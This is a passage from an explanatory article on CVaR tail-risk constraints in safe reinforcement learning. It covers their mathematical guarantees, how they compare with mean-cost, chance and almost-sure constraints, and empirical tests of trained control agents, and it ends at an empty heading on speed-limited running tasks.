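# Whether tail-risk constraints prevent catastrophic failures of learned AI systems

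## What is a tail-risk constraint, and which failures is it meant to prevent?

A tail-risk constraint limits the average harm across an AI system's worst outcomes. The designers pick a fraction of outcomes, say the worst tenth, and require that the average harm across that tenth stay below a fixed number. The usual measure of that average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which AI researchers borrowed from finance. Tail-risk constraints are part of safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to train systems to do well at a task while limiting some measured harm. Most work in that branch limits the harm averaged over all outcomes, which can stay low even when a few outcomes are severe. Tail-risk constraints are meant to prevent these rare, severe failures.

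### Policies, costs and budgets

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number called the reward after each step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation to an end or a time limit, such as a simulated robot's attempt to reach a goal or a language model's answer to one prompt. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

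Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number. At each step the designers' cost signal puts a price of zero or more on undesirable behaviour, such as touching an obstacle, and the sum of these prices is the episode's cost, *C*. The designers could simply subtract cost from reward, but they would then have to decide in advance how many metres of progress are worth one collision. Instead they set a budget, *d*, and look for the policy with the highest return among those that keep to it. This is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With *R* for the return, the standard problem is

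$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where π is the policy and the averages run over all the episodes it might produce.

Many training algorithms enforce the limit *d* with a multiplier, λ. They train the policy on reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the estimated mean cost is above *d* and lowering it when the estimate is below. Adjustments to λ depend only on the gap between the mean cost and *d*. As Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, two policies with the same mean cost therefore get the same correction, however differently their costs are spread over episodes.

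Their example is worth keeping in mind for everything that follows. A policy runs for 100 episodes. Ninety of them cost nothing and ten cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is comfortably inside a budget of 25. Yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget, and the worst tenth of episodes averages 100. A different policy that costs exactly 10 every time has the same mean, and a mean-cost constraint treats the two as equally safe. (The numbers are an illustration, though Tetteh and Fleming measured worse tails than this in trained navigation agents.)

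A constraint on mean cost can sometimes favor the option with the greater tail risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze in which an agent can reach its goal by two routes. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. The short route gives more reward and has a lower mean cost, but there is a small probability that a guard appears and pushes the cost far over the limit. An agent that considers only averages takes the short route, which is the correct choice by that criterion.

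### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two statistics describe the upper tail of a cost distribution, and both need a risk level, α. Here α is the fraction of outcomes in that tail, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10% of episodes. Many papers write the complement, 0.9, for the same tail.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α. CVaR is the average cost in the worst α fraction of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), describe VaR as the least a bank loses in its worst cases and CVaR as its average loss in them. They find it strange that VaR was the popular measure, since it is the same whether the losses beyond it are mild or ruinous.

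Write $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the quantile function of the cost, which is the cost that a fraction *u* of episodes does not exceed. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

A common, simpler definition is the average of *C*, given that *C* is at least VaR. The two definitions agree for continuous costs, but the simpler one can be badly wrong when many episodes share the same cost. In the example above, 90% of the episodes cost nothing, so VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the simpler definition averages over all 100 episodes and gives 10. The integral covers only the top tenth of the distribution, where the quantile function equals 100, and so gives 100. Ties are the normal case in AI safety, where costs are often counts of violations or yes-or-no labels.

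Another advantage of the integral form is that it remains a coherent risk measure for any distribution, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) found in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. Coherence is a short list of requirements for a sensible measure of risk. One of them, which VaR fails, is that the risk of two holdings together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

In the same example, CVaR falls as α rises. The worst 20% of episodes contain the ten bad ones and ten with zero cost, so they average 50. The worst 40% average 25, which equals the budget. At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean, 10. A mean-cost constraint is therefore the loosest CVaR constraint, and as α shrinks towards zero the constraint tightens towards a limit on the single worst outcome.

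What made CVaR practical was a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper about investment portfolios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The idea is to guess a threshold ν, pay it in full, and then pay the average overshoot above it, scaled up by 1/α. Raising ν by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes off the second term P(C > ν)/α times as much. So raising ν pays as long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than ν, and it stops paying once no more than α of them do, which is where VaR sits. At that point the expression equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR within the tail, and that sum is CVaR. (In the example, the expression equals 100 for every ν from 0 to 100, and VaR is the left end of that interval. The 1999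 derivation assumed continuous losses; *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, a sequel, covers discrete ones.)

The formula makes optimisation easier because it expresses a quantity defined through an unknown quantile as an ordinary average. A computer can estimate that average from samples and minimise it over ν and the decision variables together, without finding VaR first. If a portfolio's loss is a convex function of its holdings, the whole problem is convex and has no false local minima, and with sampled scenarios it often reduces to linear programming. For a neural network, the expression is still convex in ν but not in the network's parameters, so the guarantee against false local minima no longer holds.

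Putting CVaR in place of the mean gives the tail-constrained problem,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d.$$

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is within budget, which they check by running 100 episodes and averaging the costs of the ten worst. A tail-safe policy can still have an episode with a cost of 100 if the other nine have costs low enough to bring the average down to the budget of 25.

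### From portfolios to policies

*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) used the technique that Rockafellar and Uryasev had published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000 to maximise expected return under CVaR limits, and tested it on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks. An investor's choices generally don't affect market prices, but in reinforcement learning a change of policy changes which situations an agent encounters, and therefore the distribution of outcomes. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derived a gradient for that case, used it to train a Tetris player, and noted that the same gradient would work if CVaR were a constraint. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) addressed the constrained problem that spring. Later that year, *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization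 in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) presented algorithms for it with a proof that they converge, though only to a local solution. These algorithms limited the tail of the same cost whose mean they minimised. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gave the constraint its own cost function, and safe reinforcement learning now uses this arrangement, with separate signals for task performance and damage.

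When a constraint limits the tail of whole-episode costs, a good policy also has to track the cost accumulated so far. The same action may be harmless early in a low-cost episode but push an episode whose cost is already high into the tail. Bäuerle and Ott's result, as cited by Chow and Ghavamzadeh, is that an optimal policy for CVaR needs only the current state, the time step and the accumulated cost, rather than the complete history. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithms therefore add a running total of the cost to what the policy observes.

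### Constraint and objective

Much of the research on CVaR in reinforcement learning uses it as an objective to optimise, without setting a budget. *Return Capping* (2025), for example, trains agents to maximise the average return of their worst episodes. A CVaR objective is easy to confuse with a CVaR constraint because both use the same statistic.

Training on a CVaR objective is meant to lower the average cost of the worst outcomes as far as possible, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level. Suppose that in some task the lowest achievable average cost for the worst tenth of outcomes is 80. Training on the objective would ideally find the policy that reaches 80, and by the objective's standard that would be a complete success. If a constraint limited this cost to 25, no policy could satisfy it, and the designers would learn that they must change the task or the system, or else not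 deploy. If the lowest achievable cost were 5, training on the objective would keep sacrificing average performance until the cost reached 5, while training under the constraint could maximize return as long as the cost stayed at or below 25.

Using CVaR as an objective does not guarantee that catastrophes are prevented, because the best achievable tail may still contain many of them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that optimising CVaR "ensures the prevention of catastrophic outcomes".

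A constraint specifies a risk level, but training may not produce a policy that meets it. The convergence proofs of Chow and colleagues assume that some policy lies strictly inside the budget. Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks, training with a multiplier does not guarantee even the mean-cost limit. Any guarantee therefore applies only to a policy whose CVaR is within budget, and training with a CVaR constraint does not ensure that it is.

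### Language models

Tail-risk constraints can be applied to language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already produces fluent text and collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. Developers add the penalty because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to the responses people judged. In the terms used above, the language model is the policy, a response to a prompt is an episode, and the score is the reward. Developers can train another network to score harmfulness and use its output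 as the cost signal. A CVaR constraint then limits the average harmfulness score of the worst α fraction of responses.

### Which failures count as catastrophic

Here, a catastrophic failure means a rare outcome so harmful that good outcomes elsewhere do not make up for it. Chow and colleagues similarly describe risk as a matter of "events of small probability and high consequences". The mean is a poor measure of this risk because rare outcomes don't move it much, and because averaging lets a thousand uneventful drives offset a fatal one.

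Designers can also use constraints other than CVaR. If failure is a yes-or-no matter, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, they can limit its probability directly. Chow and colleagues call this a chance constraint, and it amounts to a limit on VaR. If even one violation is unacceptable, designers can forbid violations at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once may ruin the hardware. CVaR suits harms that nobody expects to eliminate and that vary in size, so that the severity of the worst cases matters.

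The failures in the benchmarks are much milder than catastrophes. Tetteh and Fleming use simulated running tasks in which the cost goes up by one for each step above a speed limit, so an episode with a cost of 100 has 100 steps of speeding out of at most 1,000. These tasks stand in for dangerous ones, such as driving a car or setting a patient's drug dose, which Kushwaha and colleagues discuss as uses of safe reinforcement learning.

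Whether a limit of the form CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*C*) ≤ *d* could prevent a catastrophic failure depends on four things. The first is the risk level α, because CVaR averages an outcome much rarer than α with many milder ones. The second is the data, because developers estimate the tail from a finite number of episodes, which may not include the outcome they fear. The third is how well training matches deployment, because the distribution of *C* comes from situations the system met in training, and users may bring others. The fourth is the definition of *C*, which covers only the harms that the designers thought to include, with the weights they chose.

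## What does a satisfied CVaR constraint guarantee?

Assume for now that the cost signal measures the harm people care about, that the designers know the distribution of *C* exactly, that deployment is the same as training, and that the trained policy satisfies CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*C*) ≤ *d*. The constraint then limits the probability of a catastrophe more tightly than a mean-cost constraint with the same budget would, but the probability can still be above zero. If the catastrophe is all-or-nothing, the CVaR constraint is equivalent to a mean-cost constraint with a smaller budget.

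### How often costs can exceed the budget

CVaR is an average over the tail, and VaR is the tail's lower edge, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d.$$

By the definition of VaR, the cost stays at or below VaR with probability at least 1 − α. It therefore stays at or below *d* with at least that probability, which gives the first bound:

$$P(C > d) \le \alpha.$$

When the CVaR constraint is satisfied, the probability that an episode's cost exceeds *d* is strictly less than α. If a full α fraction of episodes had costs above *d*, they would fill the tail and push its average above *d*. With α = 0.1 and *d* = 25, fewer than one episode in ten has a cost above 25. A mean-cost constraint with the same limit does almost nothing to restrict how often this happens, since a policy with a cost of 25.01 in 99.9% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean below 25.

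A limit on P(*C* > *d*) is a chance constraint. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call a CVaR constraint a "safe approximation" of it, meaning that every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, though a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint. One of Tetteh and Fleming's agents, which had to navigate around two hazards, kept within the budget of 25 in 94 of 100 test episodes, which satisfies a chance constraint at 10%. But its ten worst episodes averaged 116.2, which violates a CVaR constraint at the same level and budget. Four of those ten were within budget, so the other six must have averaged at least 177.

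Researchers in optimisation often want only the chance constraint and use CVaR because it is easier to compute with. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes CVaR as the tightest approximation that stays convex and errs only towards caution. Even so, *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that it often proves overly conservative in practice. For someone worried about catastrophes this is less of a complaint, because the extra caution comes from counting how bad the violations are. (The implication also needs the true CVaR. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that a CVaR computed from samples may not give a safe approximation.)

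### How often costs can be far over the budget

The second bound concerns some much higher cost *t*, and it needs costs to be non-negative. Let *q* be the probability that an episode costs at least *t*, where *t* is greater than *d*. All such episodes are over budget, so by the first bound *q* is below α and they all fit inside the tail. They make up a fraction *q*/α of it. Each contributes at least *t* to the tail's average, and the remaining episodes in the tail contribute at least zero. Hence

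$$d \ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \ge\ \frac{q}{\alpha}\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\alpha d}{t}.$$

Markov's inequality, a standard result about non-negative quantities, gives the corresponding bound for a mean-cost constraint. If the mean is at most *d*, then P(*C* ≥ *t*) is at most *d*/*t*. The argument is the same, with all episodes in place of the tail. At equal budgets, the CVaR bound is therefore α times the mean-cost bound. With a budget of 25, the probability of a cost of 100 or more can be as high as 25% under the mean-cost constraint, but only 2.5% under the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1. Neither bound can be improved without more information. For example, a policy that costs *t* with probability α*d*/*t*, and otherwise nothing, has a CVaR of exactly *d*, so it satisfies the CVaR constraint and reaches the bound.

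Knowing VaR does help. Call it *v*, and suppose it is above zero. Every episode in the tail costs at least *v*, so the average excess over *v* is at most *d* − *v*, and an episode that costs *t* has an excess of *t* − *v*. The same reasoning gives

$$P(C \ge t) \le \alpha\,\frac{d - v}{t - v}.$$

If *v* is 20 and *d* is 25, the probability of a cost of 1,000 is at most about 0.05%, compared with 0.25% under the cruder bound, because mild bad episodes have used up most of the budget and left little for a severe one. The bound is looser if costs can be negative, because very good episodes inside the tail can then offset very bad ones. If costs can fall to −*m*, the bound becomes α(*d* + *m*)/(*t* + *m*).

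### A smaller mean budget gives the same bounds

Could designers get this protection from a mean-cost constraint, just by choosing a smaller budget? They can. When costs are non-negative, the worst α fraction of episodes can't account for more than the total cost of all episodes. In symbols, α times CVaR is at most the mean. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \alpha d \ \implies\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d \ \implies\ \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

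In the running example, any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less automatically satisfies the CVaR constraint with a budget of 25. Markov's inequality with a mean budget of α*d* gives P(*C* ≥ *t*) ≤ α*d*/*t*, which is the second bound above. So the smaller mean budget gives as strong a guarantee about large costs as the CVaR constraint does.

The reduced mean budget of 2.5 also forbids policies that pose no tail risk. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has a CVaR of 10, well below the limit of 25, but its mean is four times the reduced budget. If the agent can't do anything useful without some small, steady cost, the reduced budget may rule out every useful policy, whereas the CVaR constraint allows a cost of up to 25 in every episode. Little is lost if a good policy usually costs nothing, and Tetteh and Fleming did obtain some tail-safe policies by lowering the mean-cost target.

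Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation and describe a similar one. Suppose a robot must avoid certain states, and its designers want to limit the probability that it ever enters one. That probability is hard to optimise directly, but it can't exceed the expected number of visits to those states, so a mean-cost constraint on visits is enough. This constraint is too strict, however, when a robot that enters an unsafe state tends to stay there, because a single failure then counts many times.

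### All-or-nothing catastrophes

Now suppose that a catastrophe costs *K* and happens with probability *p*, and that every other episode costs nothing. If *p* is below α, the tail contains all the catastrophes along with some harmless episodes, and its average is *Kp*/α. If *p* is α or more, the tail contains only catastrophes and its average is *K*. Together,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = K \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

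For any budget *d* below *K*, the constraint CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*C*) ≤ *d* therefore holds exactly when *pK* ≤ α*d*. Since *pK* is the mean cost, the CVaR constraint here permits exactly the same policies as a mean-cost constraint with budget α*d*, rather than only implying the same bounds.

With *K* = 1000, α = 0.1 and *d* = 25, the CVaR constraint permits a catastrophe in 0.25% of episodes, while a mean-cost constraint with *d* = 25 permits one in 2.5%. This tenfold improvement comes entirely from the smaller effective budget, α*d*. A mean-cost constraint with a budget of 2.5 would permit the same 0.25%, and so would a CVaR constraint with α = 0.01 and *d* = 250. As long as *d* is below *K*, only the product α*d* matters.

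If we assign an infinite loss to a catastrophe because any finite value seems wrong, CVaR is infinite for every policy that has any chance of causing one. Any finite limit on CVaR then rules out all of these policies, whether careful or reckless. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* notes that CVaR approximations may become vacuous in this way when the loss can be infinite with positive probability. A chance constraint still works in that case because it depends only on the probability of a catastrophe.

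### What happens over many episodes

A probability of 0.25% per episode sounds small, but deployed systems run for many episodes. If 1,000 episodes are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{1000} \approx 0.92.$$

The expected number is 2.5, and the chance of at least one passes 50% at the 277th episode. The policy satisfies its constraint throughout, because the constraint limits the cost distribution of a single episode and does not depend on the number of episodes.

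To keep the chance of any catastrophe in 1,000 episodes to 1%, the designers would need *p* to be about one in 100,000. With *K* still at 1000, α*d* would have to fall from 2.5 to 0.01, a factor of 250. For a system that runs for a million episodes, α*d* would have to be a thousand times smaller still.

The formula assumes that episodes fail independently. If the same flaw causes failures in many episodes at once, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is higher than the formula gives. The expected number is still 2.5, so when catastrophes do occur, there are more of them. Designers could instead treat the whole deployment as one episode and constrain its total cost. The 0.25% would then apply to the whole deployment, but designers would need to know the distribution of outcomes across deployments, which is much harder to learn than the distribution across single runs.

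### The same result in classification

Researchers studying classifiers, which assign a label to each input, had already found this equivalence. They usually judge a classifier by its zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This loss is the same as that of the all-or-nothing catastrophe with *K* = 1.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied a method meant to make classifiers more robust by training them on the worst reweighting of the data, within a set limit on how far the weights may move. They proved that under zero-one loss, classifiers rank in the same order by worst-case loss as by average loss, as long as the worst-case loss is below 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, extended this to CVaR, which is also a worst-case average over certain reweightings,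 and called it "a very pessimistic result". Their proof uses the formula above, in which the CVaR of zero-one loss is the smaller of 1 and the average loss divided by α. The classifier with the fewest errors overall therefore also has the lowest CVaR.

In practice, training replaces zero-one loss with a smooth loss that depends on how confidently wrong the classifier is, so the two criteria can disagree. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that the reweighting method they studied amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but doesn't generally make its error rate more robust. By the same reasoning, replacing a yes-or-no catastrophe label with a graded score to make CVaR useful helps only if the grades correspond to real differences in harm.

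The theorem covers deterministic classifiers, and Zhai and colleagues avoid it by using randomised ones. Take five classifiers, each 90% accurate, such that at least four of the five are right on every input, and pick one at random each time. Every input has an expected loss of at most 0.2, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, whereas a single classifier of the same accuracy would have a CVaR of 1. This is useful for fairness, since no group of inputs gets wrong answers all the time, but the error rate is still one in ten. The CVaR improves because the loss is averaged over the random choice before the tail is taken. If the tail is taken over the actual outcomes, each of which is either right or wrong, the CVaR is 1 again. Actual outcomes are what matter for catastrophes, so spreading the same number of them more evenly over situations helps little.

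### When severity varies

CVaR can distinguish between policies that have the same mean cost and the same frequency of violations but differ in how bad their worst episodes are. Consider two policies, again with α = 0.1 and *d* = 25. The first has a cost of 30 in 5% of episodes and 3 in the rest. The second has a cost of 87 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 4.35 and exceed *d* in 5% of episodes, but their CVaRs are 16.5 and 43.5, so only the first satisfies the constraint.

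The table compares these two with the policy that always costs 10 and a policy with a rare catastrophe. The last column shows an almost-sure constraint, which requires the cost to stay within budget with probability one.

| Policy | Mean ≤ 25 | P(*C* > 25) ≤ 10% | CVaR ≤ 25 | Mean ≤ 2.5 | *C* ≤ 25 almost surely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 30 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
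| 87 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 1,000 in 0.25% of episodes, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The third row shows the advantage of CVaR over the chance constraint. The chance constraint limits only how often violations happen, while the CVaR constraint also limits the total harm they do. Since all over-budget episodes lie in the tail, their combined cost, averaged over all episodes, is at most α*d*. In the example, that is an average of no more than 2,500 per 1,000 episodes. The chance constraint gives no such limit, because the 10% of episodes it allows to go over budget could each have any cost.

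The policy in the fourth row is more worrying. On average, one in 400 episodes has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have zero cost. The worst 40 then average exactly 25. CVaR is an ordinary average over the tail, so the 39 harmless episodes there offset the catastrophe just as they would in the mean. This policy also meets the smaller mean budget, while the policy with a constant cost of 10 exceeds it.

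### Requiring safety in every episode

An almost-sure constraint excludes the rare catastrophe in the fourth row over any number of repetitions. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for such constraints in *Sauté RL* with the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Their method lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains during an episode and makes the task objective infinitely bad once the budget runs out. An agent that solves this problem exactly never exceeds its budget if any policy can avoid it. In practice, they replace infinity with a large finite number, so the solution is approximate.

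A small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how differently an agent can behave when damage is limited with probability one rather than only in expectation. The agent chooses repeatedly between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If damage must be at most 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage must be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies have an expected reward of 5, so the stronger guarantee doesn't reduce expected reward in this example. But under the second policy, about a third of episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and the worst tenth average about 17.6.

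A CVaR constraint lies between these two and approaches the almost-sure constraint as α goes to zero. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prefer not to go to that limit in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, because methods that consider only the worst case can produce overly pessimistic policies with poor average performance.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the almost-sure idea to language models. Its method tracks a safety budget while the model generates a response, without changing the model's weights, and aims for safe responses "with a probability approaching one". How close to one the probability needs to be depends on the application. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would still mean about 100 unsafe responses in a million.

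For many tasks, the only way to satisfy an almost-sure constraint is not to attempt the task, because any attempt has some probability of ending in catastrophe through bad luck alone. A CVaR constraint can still distinguish a policy that fails in 0.25% of episodes from one that fails in 2.5%, but deploying the better policy means accepting that some of its episodes may end in catastrophe.

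## Do trained control agents keep their worst episodes within budget?

The bounds derived so far hold only for a policy that satisfies its constraint. Researchers have checked whether trained policies do so by running them many times in simulated control tasks, with mixed results. Agents that learn to run under a speed limit often keep even their worst episodes within budget. Agents that must steer past obstacles mostly fail when tested on their worst tenth of episodes, and training on CVaR has not reliably fixed this.

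### How a CVaR constraint enters training

An agent has to judge an action long before the episode ends. Most current methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict what will follow from a given action in a given situation. An ordinary cost critic predicts the average future cost. A quantile critic predicts a set of quantiles, such as the costs that 50% and 90% of all futures stay below.

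The critic learns each quantile from unequal penalties for guessing too low and too high. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is nine times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high by the same amount, so the guess settles where about nine outcomes in ten fall below it. The target for each guess is the current step's cost plus the critic's prediction from the next situation, which the algorithm multiplies by a discount factor (usually 0.99) so that distant costs count for less. The average of the top α of the predicted quantiles estimates CVaR for that situation and action.

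Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, set out the rest of the recipe. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the predicted future reward of action *a* in situation *s*, and *Z*(*s*, *a*) for the predicted distribution of future cost. The policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s,a))\,\big],$$

plus a bonus for varied actions, which keeps it exploring. The multiplier λ, the price of tail cost, now follows the gap between CVaR and the budget:

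$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size and the hat marks the CVaR of the costs in recent training episodes.

Yang and colleagues published Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) in 2021, and later work often uses it as a baseline. WCSAC instead adjusts λ using the critic's estimate of CVaR. Keswani and colleagues object that if the critic underestimates CVaR early in training, λ stays too low and violations continue.

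### Why the trained policy can still miss its budget

The multiplier reacts to violations after they happen, while the policy it is meant to correct keeps changing. This can ruin the policy, as Tetteh and Fleming found when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with this kind of multiplier. The return reached 2,715 about two-thirds of the way through training, but the final policy scored −628, which made it useless even though it was tail-safe. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, report a similar problem with WCSAC, which can become overly conservative if it violates the constraint heavily at the start.

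Kim and Oh replace the multiplier with a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. Within that limit, they look for the update that earns the most reward while keeping the estimated CVaR within budget. They derive an upper bound on the true CVaR after an update, but their algorithm leaves out the bound's correction terms because including them would make the updates too small. Tangri and Calliess, who use trust regions for a chance constraint, say that none of their updates guarantees that the new policy satisfies the constraint.

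Errors in the critic can also break the guarantee that CVaR stays within budget. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR can be off by as much as δ/√α, or about 3.2δ at α = 0.1. Subtracting this margin from the budget would restore the guarantee, but δ depends on the true cost distribution, which is unknown. They instead use the full budget and argue that δ is small because the critic's training loss becomes low. That is weak evidence, since the loss compares the critic with targets built partly from its own predictions.

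Some methods, including the original WCSAC and Kim and Oh's, avoid learning quantiles by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise, this formula gives about 63, but the true value is 100. The error can be much larger further into the tail. Tangri and Calliess trained a robot whose cost exceeded its limit in about one in 500 episodes. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it would have done so in about one in a billion.

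The constraint applies to the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, but even a perfect critic would predict only the discounted cost from the present situation onwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 300 steps ahead counts for about 5% of one now. An agent that commits a violation on every step of a 1,000-step episode has a cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of about 100. The prediction also leaves out the cost already accumulated in the episode, unless the designers add a running total to the agent's observations, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh did.

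Computing the tail average separately for each situation can also hide risk. Suppose the current policy incurs a cost of 100 in one obstacle layout out of ten and no cost in the others, and the agent can see from the start which layout it faces. Future cost is then certain in each layout, so the critic's tail average equals its mean, which is 100 in the bad layout and 0 elsewhere. The penalty averaged over starting situations is therefore 10, the same as a mean-cost critic would give, although the CVaR of whole episodes is 100. A multiplier that tracks whole episodes will rise in response, but it increases the penalty weight on cost in every situation.

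### The tails that mean-cost methods leave

Because of these gaps, the useful test is to stop training, run the policy and look at the costs of complete episodes. Tetteh and Fleming did this on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the navigation tasks used a new layout for each episode. A policy again counted as tail-safe if the ten worst of 100 episodes had an average cost of no more than 25.

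Tetteh and Fleming started with five standard methods that limit mean cost. Three (SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) add a Lagrange multiplier to a common reinforcement learning algorithm, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. In the PointGoal1 task, the agent must reach a goal among hazards, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, it must press the right button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. None of the nine combinations of method and task they report was tail-safe. The mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

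Most of these figures are weak evidence against mean-cost constraints, because in eight of the nine cases the policy missed the mean budget too, with mean costs of 47 to 87. Those cases show little about what happens when a policy meets the constraint it was trained on. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. Its worst 10% of episodes accounted for about 73% of the total cost, and the other 90% had an average cost of less than 6. CPO also had a return of only 2.9, against about 25 for the three best methods, so it earned much less reward and its worst episodes were still over budget.

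### Stronger constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a constraint aimed at the tail would do better. They tried four families of methods in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

In 13 runs, a critic learned to predict whether the agent could still avoid a violation. In one version, the agent pursued reward only where the critic predicted that it could, and elsewhere minimised the predicted violation. Four runs used the remaining-budget method of *Sauté RL*. Twelve kept an ordinary mean-cost critic but set the multiplier from the costs of the last ten training episodes, using either their CVaR at α = 0.1, which with ten episodes is just the cost of the worst one, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The remaining nine used a 32-quantile critic and a multiplier that tracked the CVaR of whole-episode costs.

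All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above roughly 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. The multiplier methods kept a high return only when the multiplier was close to zero, and then even their mean cost was far over budget.

The agent that stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes had a tail cost of 116.2, oddly high for an agent that earned almost nothing (its return was −0.4). McCarthy and colleagues describe the obstacles in PointGoal1 as static, so an agent that stayed at a safe starting point would presumably have no cost. If so, training failed to find even a worthless policy that was safe in the tail. However, each configuration had only one training run, and Tetteh and Fleming give the standard post-training test for only 17 policies on PointGoal1, one of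 them unconstrained. For the rest they rely on training logs.

### Running under a speed limit

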